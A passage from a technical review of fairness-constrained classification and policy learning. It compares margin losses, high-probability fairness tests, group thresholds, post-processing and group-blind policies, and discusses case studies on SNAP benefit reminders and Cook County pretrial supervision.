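1/√ñ_z = 1/√n_z + α·(1/√n_(z,a) + 1/√n_(z,b)),

and α is now the weight on fairness. With α = 1, a label with 5,000 examples from each group has an adjusted size of about 680. If the same 10,000 examples consist of 9,900 from one group and 100 from the other, the adjusted size is only 69, and the margin should be about 1.8 times as wide. The analyst can widen it further for the smaller group alone. In training, the method subtracts the required margin from the output for the correct class before computing the loss, so an example with a correct prediction still has a high loss until its margin is wide enough. The network needs people's group membership only during training.

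The method fits easily into the reduction. Fairlearn's grid search supplies the adjusted labels and weights as usual, and the network trains on them with the modified loss. Deng and colleagues prove that exponentiated gradient keeps the same bound on the number of rounds, but they use grid search for the large network because exponentiated gradient would have to store every intermediate model.

On CelebA, the task was to predict blond hair, with groups defined by gender. The figures are violations of equalized odds.

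| Permitted violation | Ordinary loss: training | Ordinary loss: test | FIFA: training | FIFA: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.7% | 20.3% | 5.3% | 2.8% |
| 5% | 9.5% | 17.9% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| 10% | 11.4% | 26.2% | 3.1% | 2.7% |

An earlier loss, which gives rare labels wider margins but does not adjust for groups, had test violations between 3.0% and 5.6%, so margins alone account for much of the improvement. Deng and colleagues chose each method's settings by its results on the test data. This makes all the test figures too optimistic and probably helps FIFA most, since it has the most settings to tune. FIFA kept its advantage when they reran the chosen settings 20 times, but the reruns do not remove this bias.

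The problem was much smaller for logistic regression on smaller datasets. Using exponentiated gradient with the ordinary loss and a permitted violation of 1%, the violation on the Adult income data was 6.8% in training and 6.7% on the test data. FIFA lowered the test violation to 2.8%. On the Dutch census data, the test violation was 4.4% with either loss.

All of these experiments use known labels. In policy learning, the label is the sign of a noisy score, and requiring a wide margin around a small group's labels could make the network fit their noise more closely. The wide-margin remedy therefore applies less well to policy learning than the finding that a flexible policy's gap on its training data is weak evidence of its gap on new data.

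### Testing a policy before using it

Data not used in training provide better evidence, and some methods return a policy only when they have that evidence. *Offline Contextual Bandits with High Probability Fairness Guarantees* (Metevier, Giguere and colleagues, 2019) presents one such algorithm, RobinHood. (In machine learning, an offline contextual bandit is the problem of learning a policy from recorded decisions.) The user chooses a fairness definition and a probability, such as 5%, and the paper proves that RobinHood returns an unfair policy with at most that probability.

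RobinHood finds a candidate policy on one part of the data. On the other part, it calculates an upper confidence bound on the candidate's violation. It returns the policy if the bound is within the limit, and otherwise reports that it found no solution. An analyst who adjusts a rejected policy and tests it again on the same data loses the guarantee, because with enough attempts one will pass by chance. RobinHood therefore predicts the test result while choosing the candidate, using only the first part of the data and widened confidence intervals.

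The fairness definition does not have to be linear in π, because the test evaluates one fixed policy and does not need to divide the violation among individuals. For example, a user can limit a ratio of error rates, which the reduction cannot handle directly. Metevier and colleagues applied the method to a tutoring system, loan approval and predictions of reoffending.

Small groups are again the obstacle. Suppose the limit on the gap is 5 points in either direction, the required confidence is 95%, and the larger group is large enough that its treatment rate is known almost exactly. With Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound that holds for any distribution, a policy with a measured gap of zero passes only if the test data include at least 738 people from the smaller group. The usual normal approximation would require about 370 at a treatment rate of 40%, but its guarantee is approximate.

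*Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits* (2025) argues that RobinHood's black-box candidate search and high-probability guarantee make it hard to scale to large, high-dimensional datasets and may lead to severe trade-offs between performance and fairness. The paper's own method uses doubly robust estimates for both the reward and the fairness constraint.

The test itself is easy to run and works for a policy from any source, so the first criticism does not apply to it. An agency could set aside some of its data, train with the reduction on the rest, and use the test only to decide whether to adopt the result. Zhou's procedure always returns a policy, and its margins make a violation less likely but do not certify that there is none. The test can reject a fair policy for lack of data. The agency then keeps its current rule, which never had to pass the test and may have a larger gap.

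## Group thresholds as an alternative to reweighted training

The methods so far build the fairness penalty into training, so changing the penalty requires retraining the classifier. If the policy can take any form and use group membership, the analyst can instead estimate treatment effects once and choose a separate threshold for each group.

Let τ(x, a) be the average effect for people in group a with features x. At a given λ, the best policy maximises the total adjusted score of the people it treats. With no restrictions on the policy, the analyst can decide separately for each combination of features and group, and should treat people whenever their expected adjusted score is positive. Under demographic parity, this means treating people in group a when

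τ(x, a) > λ/p_a

and people in group b when

τ(x, b) > −λ/p_b.

Without the constraint, both thresholds would be zero. For the six people, λ = 0.75 gives thresholds of 1.5 and −1.5, so the policy treats persons 1, 2 and 4, as the reweighted classifier did.

Like the score adjustments, the two thresholds t_a and t_b average zero over the population, i.e. p_a·t_a + p_b·t_b = 0. To see why this is best, suppose the agency raises both groups' treatment rates by one percentage point, which leaves the gap unchanged. The additional people treated have effects close to their group's threshold, so the average outcome changes by about 0.01·(p_a·t_a + p_b·t_b). If this change were positive, the agency should treat more people in both groups, and if it were negative, it should treat fewer.

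An agency may also have a budget that covers only a share β of the population. Zhou's rule for exact demographic parity in this case is to rank people by score within each group and treat the top β of each, except people with negative scores. This exception can break parity. With the six people and β = 2/3, the rule treats persons 1 and 2 in group a but only person 4 in group b. The best policy with equal rates also treats person 5, who loses 2, for a total of 8. Zhou's rule is therefore correct only if at least a share β of each group benefits from treatment.

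### Thresholds under take-up parity

When the agency can only send letters, the sign of the adjusted score does not depend on κ, the letter's effect on take-up, as long as κ is positive. The same thresholds therefore apply to τ, which now denotes the effect of the treatment itself, not the effect of the letter.

In the earlier example, where group a's threshold is $400, the agency also writes to people in group b who would lose less than $400 from a course. Under demographic parity, the $400 threshold applies to κ·τ, so someone in group a who would gain $2,000 gets a letter only if the letter would raise their chance of enrolling by more than 20 percentage points.

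A budget makes responsiveness matter under take-up parity too. If the budget constraint has a multiplier of $100 per letter, the person who would gain $2,000 gets a letter only if κ·$1,600 exceeds $100, which requires κ to be above about 0.06.

The analyst still has to find λ, but this no longer requires training. Zhou shows that for a limit in one direction, the right λ minimises

E[max(s_λ, 0)] + λ·(ε − c₀),

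where s_λ is the expected adjusted score given a person's features and group, and c₀ is the gap without any letters. This function is convex in λ, so a simple one-dimensional search finds the minimum. The same formula works for demographic parity with c₀ = 0. For the six people with a limit of 1/6, it gives totals of 11 at λ = 0, 9.5 at λ = 0.5, 9 at λ = 1 and 9.5 at λ = 1.5. The minimum of 9 is the total of the best randomised policy.

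### The same result for classification

Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, derived thresholds of this kind for predicting labels. Suppose a bank would normally approve applicants whose probability of repaying is above c. With a penalty on the gap in approval rates, the best classifier uses the thresholds

c + λ·p_b for group a and c − λ·p_a for group b.

These are the shifts derived above, with λ on a different scale. If the bank wants equal approval rates only among people who would repay, the penalty multiplies each group's threshold by its own factor instead of adding to it.

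They also give a formula for the loss the constraint causes. For a classifier, this loss is the average distance between the applicant's probability and c, counting only applicants whose decisions the constraint changes. For treatments, the corresponding distance is the size of the effect. At λ = 0.75, for example, the constraint changes only person 3's decision, and the total falls by person 3's effect of 1. The loss is therefore small if the constraint mainly changes decisions about people for whom treatment makes little difference.

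Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*, extend the result to any number of classes. For demographic parity, each class i gets the score

P(Z = i | X = x) + Σ_u λ_(i,u)·(1 − P(A = u | X = x)/p_u),

and the classifier predicts the class with the highest score. Suppose an agency assigns people to three programmes, and the model gives someone probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. The two groups are the same size, this person has an 80% chance of belonging to group a, and the only non-zero multiplier is 0.1, for the first programme and group a. The first score falls by 0.06 to 0.34, so the prediction changes to the second programme.

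Zhang and colleagues slightly randomise the predictions to make the multipliers easier to find. The probability of each class then changes smoothly with its score. With m classes and a randomness setting of h, this adds at most h·log(m) to the error rate. For four classes and h = 0.01, the increase is at most 1.4 percentage points.

### Fitting the model once

Adjusting decisions after training is called post-processing. The analyst fits an ordinary model of outcomes or labels, and can then try any number of multipliers by moving the thresholds. Menon and Williamson tested this on a small German credit dataset, grouping people by whether they were over 25. They fitted one logistic regression for the label and one for the group, then combined the predictions. This method was generally competitive with the covariance constraint, and more accurate when they required a high level of fairness.

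In policy learning, group thresholds require a model that predicts the size of the treatment effect. The sign of the effect would be enough without a fairness constraint, but a threshold of 1.5 requires knowing who gains more than 1.5. The output g of a classifier trained with weighted logistic loss is unsuitable because the size of g also depends on the noise in the scores, and even a ranking by g can be wrong.

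The agency can achieve demographic parity even if its effect model has errors, because it can count how many people it treats in each group. But those errors may lead it to treat the wrong people. This risk is greater for treatments than for loans, because a lender can see from its records who repaid, while the agency can never observe anyone's individual treatment effect.

Thresholds can also fail when the policy has to be simple. Suppose a scorecard may contain only one question. All the men and none of the women worked in construction, and half of each group have a vocational qualification. The table shows the effect of a course, in thousands of dollars, on each of the four equally common types of people.

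| | No qualification | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 4 | 2 |
| Women | 1 | −4 |

Without a constraint, the best scorecard offers the course to former construction workers, for a total of 6 per four people. It gives all men one score and all women another, so separate thresholds can only treat everyone in a group, nobody, or a random share. If treatment rates must be equal, the best option with these thresholds is to treat everyone, for a total of 3. Training with a penalty above 0.25 instead selects the scorecard that treats people without a qualification, which has no gap between the groups and a total of 5. Thresholds on the first scorecard cannot achieve this because it does not include the question about qualifications.

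### Policies that cannot use group membership

Many agencies are not allowed to use group membership when they make decisions. The best unrestricted policy then treats people whose adjusted score, averaged over the groups they might belong to, is positive. Under demographic parity, this means τ(x) > λ·w(x), where w(x) is the average fairness weight of people with features x. To calculate w(x), the analyst needs a second model that predicts group membership from the features.

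The threshold now varies from person to person. In the earlier example, it is 0.9 for people whose features make them 80% likely to be in group a and, by symmetry, −0.9 for people whose features make them 80% likely to be in group b.

For take-up parity, Zhou's average also includes κ, which can differ between the groups. Suppose 80% of the people with certain features belong to group a and 20% to group b, and a letter raises take-up by 10 percentage points in group a and 50 in group b. More of the additional enrolments then come from group b (0.2·0.5 = 0.10) than from group a (0.8·0.1 = 0.08). At λ = $200 with equal groups, each letter to these people therefore gets a subsidy of $8, even though most of the recipients belong to group a.

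Some researchers have defended training methods that use group membership only to compute the penalty, arguing that the finished policy treats people with the same features identically. The reduction is one such method when the classifier's inputs exclude group membership. In US employment law, decisions based explicitly on a protected characteristic can count as disparate treatment, which these methods seem to avoid.

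Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, argue that policies trained using group membership but applied without it achieve equal treatment in form only. If the other features reveal the group exactly, a flexible policy can reproduce any set of group thresholds without receiving the group as an input. If they reveal it only partly, the policy favours people who resemble the typical member of the disadvantaged group.

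This happens because the threshold varies with a person's features. Suppose group a is men, group b is women, and two women would each gain 0.5 from treatment. The first has features more common among men and a threshold of 0.9, while the second has features more common among women and a threshold of −0.9. The policy treats only the second woman. With group thresholds at the same λ, both women would have a threshold of −1.5 and be treated.

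Lipton and colleagues demonstrated the effect with simulated hiring data in which past employers had considered only work experience. Men had more experience on average, and women had longer hair. A classifier trained with the covariance constraint hired men and women at nearly equal rates, but it did so by favouring long hair. It rejected several women with more than 12 years of experience because their hair was short.

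They found a milder version of this in data on about 9,000 applicants to a US master's programme. They simulated past discrimination by changing a quarter of the admitted women's labels to rejections, because men and women had nearly equal admission rates in the original data. The other features predicted gender only slightly better than chance. Even so, of the 43 test applicants who lost their places because of the fairness constraint, five were women.

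*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) raises a further concern about incentives. An admissions policy of this kind can reach parity by favouring applicants in fields that have historically attracted more women, such as human-computer interaction, over applicants in machine learning. It would then penalise women who enter male-dominated fields and could reinforce the pattern it is meant to correct.

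Group-blind classifiers can also be less accurate. Lipton and colleagues prove that, for any given pair of selection rates, no group-blind classifier can be more accurate than group thresholds. The thresholds select the people with the highest probabilities in each group, so any other way of selecting the same number replaces some of them with people who have lower probabilities. The argument also applies to treatments if one ranks people by treatment effect. Group thresholds can also be set so that nobody in the disadvantaged group loses a favourable decision because of the constraint.

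They compared the two approaches on five public datasets, with groups defined by gender or marital status. The table shows the protected group's selection rate as a percentage of the other group's. For the last column, they set the thresholds to match the accuracy of the covariance method.

| Dataset | No constraint | Covariance constraint | Group thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 31% | 29% | 53% |
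| Marketing | 82% | 102% | 100% |
| Credit default | 88% | 85% | 100% |
| Employee attrition | 65% | 69% | 100% |
| Customer attrition | 49% | 84% | 100% |

Some of these differences arise because the covariance constraint is weak and often leaves a large gap in actual decisions. On the credit data it also lowered accuracy from 82% to 74%, so the thresholds were compared against a weak baseline. The reduction would probably have done better, but the theorem also applies to it when the policy is group-blind.

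This weakens the case for preferring a group-blind policy on grounds of fairness to individuals, though it doesn't make group thresholds legal where the law forbids them. An agency that has to use a group-blind policy should check which members of the disadvantaged group lose out under it.

### Benchmark experiments

When Agarwal and colleagues introduced the reduction in 2018, they objected that post-processing needs group membership at the time of the decision and may not find the most accurate fair classifier. They compared the reduction with post-processing on four datasets of 7,918 to 60,420 people, covering US incomes, reoffending, bar exam results and Dutch occupations. The base classifiers were logistic regression and boosted decision trees, and every method could use group membership as a feature. They also tested two older methods that reweight or relabel the data once, before training.

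The reduction matched or beat all three alternatives, up to statistical uncertainty. Reweighting often left a substantial fairness gap, and relabelling was frequently less accurate and less fair than some other method. Post-processing nearly eliminated the gap, but the reduction sometimes made fewer errors with a statistically indistinguishable gap.

Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that comparisons between post-processing and other fairness methods had often been unfair to post-processing. Researchers usually required post-processing to remove the gap between groups exactly but allowed other methods some tolerance. Agarwal and colleagues, for example, ran the reduction with tolerances from 0.1 to 10 percentage points. A method may also look better only because its underlying model predicts better.

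Their experiment corrects for both. For each dataset, they did the following:

1. Train 1,000 models, 50 for each of 20 combinations of a learning algorithm and a fairness method, including plain models with no fairness method.
2. "Unprocess" each model by choosing the group thresholds that maximise accuracy, ignoring fairness. This shows how good the model's underlying predictions are.
3. Select the single model with the highest accuracy after this step.
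4. Choose new group thresholds for that model, maximising accuracy at each permitted violation of equalized odds.
5. Compare the results with all 1,000 original models on test data.

The comparison covered 11,000 models trained on six datasets with 49,000 to 2.3 million records each. Post-processing the most accurate model matched or beat every other model at every level of fairness, within the 95% confidence intervals. Exponentiated gradient was one of the two best training-time methods, but with boosted trees it took about ten times as long to train as the plain model.

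Group thresholds alone may not equalize both error rates, so a classifier that must satisfy equalized odds exactly may have to randomise some decisions in the groups it predicts best. In one example, Cruz and Hardt found that allowing a violation of five percentage points removed the need to randomise.

A 2016 theorem by Hardt and colleagues helps explain the result. If the unconstrained predictions are close to the true probabilities, post-processing them is close to optimal among all classifiers that satisfy equalized odds. Boosted trees probably estimate these probabilities well on large census datasets. Estimated treatment effects are usually much noisier, so the experiment is weaker evidence about policy learning. Cruz and Hardt also did not test images or text, and they cite earlier counterexamples in which post-processing is not optimal for other losses and restricted predictors.

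On two of the five main census tasks, the most accurate underlying model was plain boosted trees. On two others it used a method that removes correlations between the features and the group, and on the fifth it came from the grid-search version of the reduction. This favours training-time methods because it shows that fairness training can improve predictions, although some of the improvement may come from the compute it uses.

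In *Where to Intervene?*, Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026) trained classifiers on less reliable data: synthetic records generated from real data, with noise added to protect individual privacy. Across four datasets, two post-processing methods tended to offer the best balance of accuracy and fairness. Exponentiated gradient kept accuracy close to that of a model with no fairness method but did less to reduce the gaps between groups. This suggests that post-processing can still work when the training data are distorted, but noise added for privacy is not the same as noise in treatment effects.

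Post-processing can also make a fair model less fair. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) applied Fairlearn's threshold method in eight evaluations, including lending, healthcare and education. The method reduced the gap between groups in 9 of the 14 cases where it had been above 20 percentage points, but widened it in 3 of the 4 cases where it had been below 5 points. The method succeeded in each of the other five large-gap cases when Narla either excluded very small groups or fitted the thresholds on data not used to train the model. The thresholds are subject to the same sampling error as any other fairness constraint, so an agency should set aside data for choosing them. Narla did not test training-time methods.

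*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) argues that training-time methods typically achieve the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness because the model optimises both together. The scorecard example shows that this can be true for restricted policies, but Cruz and Hardt's results are evidence against it for flexible models on tabular data.

Zhang and colleagues defend training on different grounds. They argue that it can correct bias in a network's internal representation of the data, while post-processing only changes the outputs. If so, doing both might work better than either alone. They tested this on two tabular datasets by training with a fairness penalty until the gap fell below a set level and then post-processing the result. The combination generally performed between the two separate methods. They compared their training-time and post-processing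 methods with different competitors, so the main results do not show which of the two is better.

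## Fair policies learned from real decision data

Most of the experiments so far concern labels that are eventually observed, such as whether a borrower repaid. Zhou applies take-up parity and its threshold policies to records of treatment decisions in two case studies, one on reminders to renew food benefits and one on pretrial supervision of defendants.

### Reminders to renew food benefits

Households that receive SNAP, the US food assistance programme, must complete an interview every year or lose their benefits, even if they still qualify. In a San Francisco pilot, clients could sign up for a text message about the deadline. About 80% of the clients were nonwhite. Zhou treats the message as the recommendation, the interview as the treatment and the next year's benefits as the outcome. Zhou calls the pilot a randomised trial, but clients chose whether to sign up, so the estimates rely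 on the assumption of no hidden confounding.

For each client, Zhou estimated κ, the increase in the chance of completing the interview caused by the message, and τ, the increase in benefits caused by the interview. The score for sending a message is κ·τ. Large values of τ were more common among nonwhite clients, and large values of κ among white clients. One possible reason is that some applicants do not speak English.

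The groups also differed in whether the clients with the most to gain were the ones who responded to messages. The rank correlation between τ and κ was 0.68 among white clients and 0.45 among nonwhite clients. This matters because the average gain among the people a policy selects is

average τ × average κ + covariance of τ and κ.

Suppose the interview is worth $1,000 to one client and $3,000 to another, and a message raises one client's chance of attending by 10 percentage points and the other's by 30. If the $3,000 client is more responsive, the average expected gain is ($100 + $900)/2 = $500. If the $1,000 client is more responsive, each client's expected gain is $300, so the average is also $300.

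Zhou then looked at who would receive a message if the agency selected everyone above some cut-off score. For a wide range of moderate budgets, the selected white clients had higher average scores than the selected nonwhite clients. The interview benefited both groups about equally, but the message increased attendance more among the white clients. Zhou concludes that the disparity comes almost entirely from responsiveness, and that the agency should improve its outreach, for example by helping people schedule the interview. A fairness constraint could redistribute the messages without making them more effective.

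The evidence for this conclusion is mixed. Both effects are noisy estimates, and noise can weaken a correlation more in one group than in the other. One of Zhou's tables also suggests that messages to nonwhite clients are worth at least as much as messages to white clients. Messages to the top-scoring 10% of white clients gain an average of $39.37 each, and the agency could message the top-scoring 29.2% of nonwhite clients before their average fell to that amount. Since the average falls as messages reach clients with lower scores, messages to the top 10% of nonwhite clients must gain at least $39.37 each on average. Zhou instead reads the table as a sign that nonwhite clients need more outreach for the same improvement.

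Clients with a higher predicted chance of signing up tended to have less to gain. The rank correlation between that chance and τ was −0.28, which supports sending reminders by default.

### Pretrial supervision in Cook County

The court system in Cook County, Illinois, uses a matrix of two risk scores to determine which defendants to recommend for supervision with electronic monitoring. One score predicts missed court dates and the other predicts new arrests, and a judge then makes the decision. In Zhou's analysis, which uses only defendants whom judges released, the treatment is supervised release and the outcome is a missed court date. Here κ measures how much a recommendation raises the chance that the judge orders supervision.

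Because supervision is a burden, Zhou minimises a loss that adds 100 for each missed court date and 20 for each supervised person. With these weights, supervision is worthwhile if it lowers a defendant's chance of missing court by more than 20 percentage points. For two groups of equal size, a fairness penalty with λ = 5 raises this threshold to 30 points in the group with more supervision and lowers it to 10 points in the other.

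In the first analysis, Zhou varies λ and applies the resulting threshold policy at each value. As λ rises, the supervision rate for nonwhite defendants falls substantially, while the rate for white defendants and the total cost rise only a little. The gap between women and men can be narrowed much less. Zhou plots these results as curves but doesn't tabulate the values.

An appendix reports a similar sweep for a lottery that let low-income adults in Oregon enrol in public health insurance. The objective was twice the number of doctor visits plus the share of people with insurance. Raising λ narrowed the racial gap in enrolment by about six percentage points and the gender gap by about four, while the objective fell by only 0.01 to 0.02, equivalent to at most 0.01 visits per person.

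The second Cook County analysis uses linear programming to redesign the matrix. The current matrix gives everyone with the same scores the same recommendation, so the records don't show how judges would have responded to the opposite one. Zhou puts bounds on these missing responses by assuming that they differ only by a limited amount from judges' responses in similar cases, and that recommending supervision never makes it less likely. The program sets the recommendation in each cell of the matrix to minimise the cost plus λ times the racial gap, under the worst responses the bounds allow. The new matrix may recommend supervision for no larger a share of defendants than the current one does, about 18%. If it recommends supervision for a defendant, it must also do so for those with higher scores.

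| Scorecard | Fairness penalty | Racial gap in supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Current matrix | None | 0.0572 |
| New matrix | None | 0.0246 |
| New matrix, split by age | None | 0.0229 |
| New matrix, split by age | Yes | 0.0217 |

The gaps for the new scorecards are worst-case values. The figure is similar, at 0.0263, if unrecorded factors can change the odds of supervision by up to about 25%.

Redesigning the matrix to minimise cost, without a fairness penalty, produced almost all of the improvement, reducing the gap by 0.0326. Adding the penalty reduced it by only another 0.0012 in the version split by age, and could not reduce it at all in the simpler version. As far as Zhou knows, nobody had previously used data to optimise the current thresholds. The new matrix recommends supervision only for the defendants most likely to miss court, and a rule that supervises fewer people tends to have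 a smaller gap anyway. The result is therefore stronger evidence for redesigning old scorecards than for adding fairness constraints to them.

Neither case study tests the reduction with a weighted logistic loss. The food-benefit study imposes no fairness constraint. The Cook County study uses threshold policies and linear programming, and it uses logistic regression only to model outcomes and judges' responses. Zhou gives the weighted logistic loss in a footnote, but the printed formula omits the factor g from its last term, so minimising it would lead to a policy that treats nobody.

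### Other ways to learn a fair policy

Several groups have developed methods that do not put a price on the gap. Viviano and Bradic (2020), in *Fair Policy Targeting*, start from welfare. They consider only Pareto-optimal policies, for which no permitted alternative makes one group better off without making the other worse off, and choose the least unfair of these. Every Pareto-optimal policy maximises

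α·W_a + (1 − α)·W_b

for some α between 0 and 1, where W_a and W_b are the groups' average gains. Viviano and Bradic compute this maximum for a grid of values of α. A mixed-integer program then finds the least unfair policy that reaches the maximum for at least one of them. They prove that the policy's excess unfairness shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and that no method can improve on this rate in general.

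The six-person example shows the advantage when the agency can treat at most three people. The best fixed policy with equal treatment rates treats persons 1 and 4, for gains of 5 in group a and 2 in group b. Treating person 2 as well raises group a's gain to 8 and leaves group b's unchanged. Viviano and Bradic's method would therefore select the policy that treats all three, with a gap of 1/3. Their method also allows measures of unfairness that are not linear in π, but it cannot guarantee a small gap. Without the three-person limit, the only Pareto-optimal policy treats persons 1 to 4, so the method would select a policy with a gap of 2/3. The reduction can meet any feasible limit on the gap, handles more than two groups, and needs only a classifier, whereas their method needs integer programming.

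Frauen, Melnychuk and Feuerriegel (2024) remove information about group membership from the policy's inputs. One neural network turns each person's features into a new representation from which it should be impossible to predict their group. A second network learns the policy from this representation, using doubly robust scores. If the representation is independent of the group, so is any policy that uses it. The second stage can also promote fairness in outcomes. The reduction doesn't produce a reusable representation, so it would have to start again for each new objective. However, it can allow a small gap between groups where that is worthwhile, and it measures the gap in actual decisions. A representation may still contain information about the group that went undetected in training.

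In *FairITR*, Chen, Qian and Chen (2026) extend this approach to more than two treatments and train both parts together. Their training loss comes from weighted classification, as in the reduction. They add a penalty on the covariance between the group and the policy network's output, and a second network trained to predict the group. They report much smaller gaps on three real datasets, with average outcomes close to those of existing methods. The tests on CelebA showed that a covariance penalty alone would be weak protection.

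Bearth and colleagues transform the features before learning a decision tree. For instance, an analyst can replace each person's earnings with their rank within their own group. A tree that splits at the 60th percentile then selects the same share of each group. Since percentiles are hard to interpret, the method converts the splits back into original units, so the 60th percentile might become $30,000 for men and $22,000 for women. In the Swiss data on employment programmes, the transformation made assignments much fairer and lowered average employment only slightly. Some people gained and others lost, mostly among those with weak ties to the labour market.

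The result is a short, readable rule that handles several programmes without searching for multipliers. However, the transformation removes group differences from every feature it covers, even differences that help predict who benefits. If the analyst transforms each feature separately, a tree that combines two features can still favour one group, because the features may be correlated differently in the two groups. Computing ranks within groups also requires knowing each person's group at the time of the decision. The reduction, by contrast, can produce a group-blind policy and penalises only the gap that the policy creates.

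*Optimal Transport Learning* (Cui, Ji and colleagues, 2025) adjusts a policy after training. The method takes each person's rank within their own group, looks up the value of g at that rank in every group, and averages these values, weighting by group size. The new values have the same distribution in each group, so treating everyone above zero gives equal treatment rates. In the six-person example, the highest scores in the two groups, 5 and 2, average 3.5, the second-highest average 0.5, and the lowest average −1.5. The new policy therefore treats the top two people in each group (persons 1, 2, 4 and 5). Its total gain of 8 is the best possible with equal rates.

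If g is the treatment effect, the cut-off falls at the rank where p_a·t_a + p_b·t_b = 0, which is the condition for the best group thresholds. But Cui and colleagues take g from outcome weighted learning, where its size does not measure the effect. The two groups' treatment rates are still equal, but they may be too high or too low.

For a looser fairness limit, the method mixes the original and adjusted values, so that people with large treatment effects mostly keep their original decisions. In one simulation, raising the lower group's treatment rate from 54% to 81% of the other group's reduced the average outcome from 11.32 to 11.11, and full parity reduced it to 10.89. In another, full parity reduced the average outcome by almost a fifth. On data from 335 applicants to a Canadian entrepreneurship programme, the method made admission rates for women and men nearly equal. This result is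 weak evidence about future applicants because the data included only 89 women, half of them used for testing.

The method can correct an existing policy using only the features and groups of the people it will apply to, whereas the reduction needs outcome data and retraining. But the method covers only demographic parity, requires each person's group membership, and makes a simple policy harder to explain.

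Bian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Double Fairness Policy Learning*, consider the fairness of decisions and outcomes together. They compare people who differ only in their group, and measure the average squared difference in the decisions they receive and in their expected outcomes. They keep the policies for which neither measure can improve without worsening the other, and choose the one with the highest value.

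A weighted sum of the two measures can miss some of these policies. Suppose three policies score (0, 0.8), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.8, 0). With equal weights, the middle policy has the worst sum, and no other weights make it the best. Bian and colleagues instead minimise the larger of the two weighted measures. With equal weights, that value is 0.25 for the middle policy and 0.4 for the others, so their method finds the middle policy.

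They tested the method on 18,276 Belgian car insurance records, where the decision was whether to classify a customer as high-risk.

| Fairness goal | Value | Unfairness in decisions | Unfairness in outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −9.38 | 0.33 | 1.14 |
| Decisions only | −10.22 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| Outcomes only | −10.34 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Both | −10.16 | 0.03 | 0.18 |

The combined method had the highest value of the three fair policies, but its value was still 8% lower than that of the unconstrained policy. The data contained no premiums, so Bian and colleagues generated them and adjusted them by gender, which created part of the disparity. On the Canadian programme data, with a cap on admissions, their method lowered the share of people who went on to work in start-ups by only about one percentage point.

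The reduction as derived here cannot handle these squared measures, because they are not linear in π. But under this definition, any policy that ignores group membership is perfectly fair in its decisions, even if other features lead to very different treatment rates. Also, if some policy is perfectly fair by both measures, the method aims for it however low its value, whereas the reduction can stop at an acceptable gap.

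### Outcomes seen only for approved people

A lender observes repayment only for the applicants it approves. If it rejects everyone of a certain kind, overlap fails, and no choice of weights can fix this.

The lender knows it earns nothing from a rejected applicant. If it approves applicants with features x with probability e(x), the inverse-propensity score is D·Y/e(x), where D is 1 for approved applicants and 0 for rejected ones, and Y is the profit from an approved loan. Rejected applicants therefore score zero and have no weight in training. Under demographic parity, however, their group membership still counts towards the gap, so their adjusted score is −λ·w and the penalty alone determines their labels.

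To learn about the people it would usually reject, the lender has to approve some of them. This is called exploration. If it approves a random 10% of them, each approved applicant's outcome counts ten times in the scores.

Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues (2019), in *Equal Opportunity in Online Classification with Partial Feedback*, build exploration into a learner that makes decisions as applicants arrive:

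1. Approve everyone for an initial period, and use their outcomes to estimate the fairness constraint.
2. Estimate the cost of each decision from the outcomes seen so far, and solve the fair cost-sensitive problem with the reduction of Agarwal and colleagues.
3. Make decisions with a random mixture of policies that is varied enough to provide evidence about every promising policy.
4. Update the estimates and the mixture as new outcomes arrive.

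The constraint is linear, so a mixture of fair policies is also fair. Approving everyone with the same small extra probability does not create a gap either, because it affects all groups equally, but exploring more in one group than in another could.

Exploration costs the lender money, and a strict fairness guarantee requires more exploration. In an initial period with N applicants, the lender can estimate the fairness gap to within roughly 1/√N but may make up to N bad loans. Bechavod and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on the trade-off between fairness and mistakes. If the lender tolerates a fairness violation that shrinks slowly as applicants arrive, the constraint does not change the rate at which mistakes accumulate.

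### When parity makes both groups worse off

Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Be Fair*, also learn by exploring, but they object to parity constraints. In their example, a programme has $6,000 to give people rides to court. A ride costs $10 for people in group a and $30 for people in group b, who live farther away. Each ride prevents a missed court date with probability 0.2. Spending everything on group a pays for 600 rides and prevents 120 missed dates on average, while splitting the money equally between the groups pays for 400 rides and prevents 80.

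In that example, group b at least receives some rides, but parity can also harm both groups, as the six-person example shows. The unconstrained policy has a total gain of 9 in group a and 2 in group b. The best policy with equal rates withholds treatment from person 3, who would benefit, and treats person 5, whom treatment harms, so the gains fall to 8 and 0.

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues propose asking the people affected by a programme, and those responsible for it, how much they would give up for more equal spending. Their algorithm then maximises an objective that includes these preferences.

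The two approaches are closely related through the multiplier λ. When the best policy is at the limit, λ is the amount by which the average outcome would rise per unit of additional gap. For the six people, narrowing the gap from 2/3 to 1/3 lowers the average outcome by 0.5 per unit of gap, and closing the rest lowers it by 1 per unit, so someone willing to give up 0.75 per unit would stop at 1/3. An agency can therefore enter a stated preference directly as λ. It can also start with a limit and check the λ it implies. If the limit means giving up $200 of average earnings for each percentage point by which the gap narrows, the agency may decide to loosen it.

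There are still reasons to prefer a limit on the gap. If the agency fixes λ, the gap can change whenever the population or the estimates change, while a court or regulator may require a specific maximum. People also disagree about exchange rates, and a survey does not settle whose answer should count. The recorded outcome may also omit something important. In Cook County, the penalty of 20 for supervising someone must represent all the harm that supervision does. If this figure is too low for a group that already faces heavy surveillance, maximising the stated objective will not protect them.

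The exchange rate only partly answers the welfare objection, because λ is the same whether the policy narrows the gap by withholding a useful treatment from group a or by extending one to group b. The agency can add a minimum gain for each group. This constraint is linear in π, so it can be included in the adjusted score. For a group with share p_u and a multiplier μ on its minimum, the original score ψ becomes ψ·(1 + μ/p_u) before the fairness penalty. Zhou allows a similar condition on the overall value relative to an existing policy.

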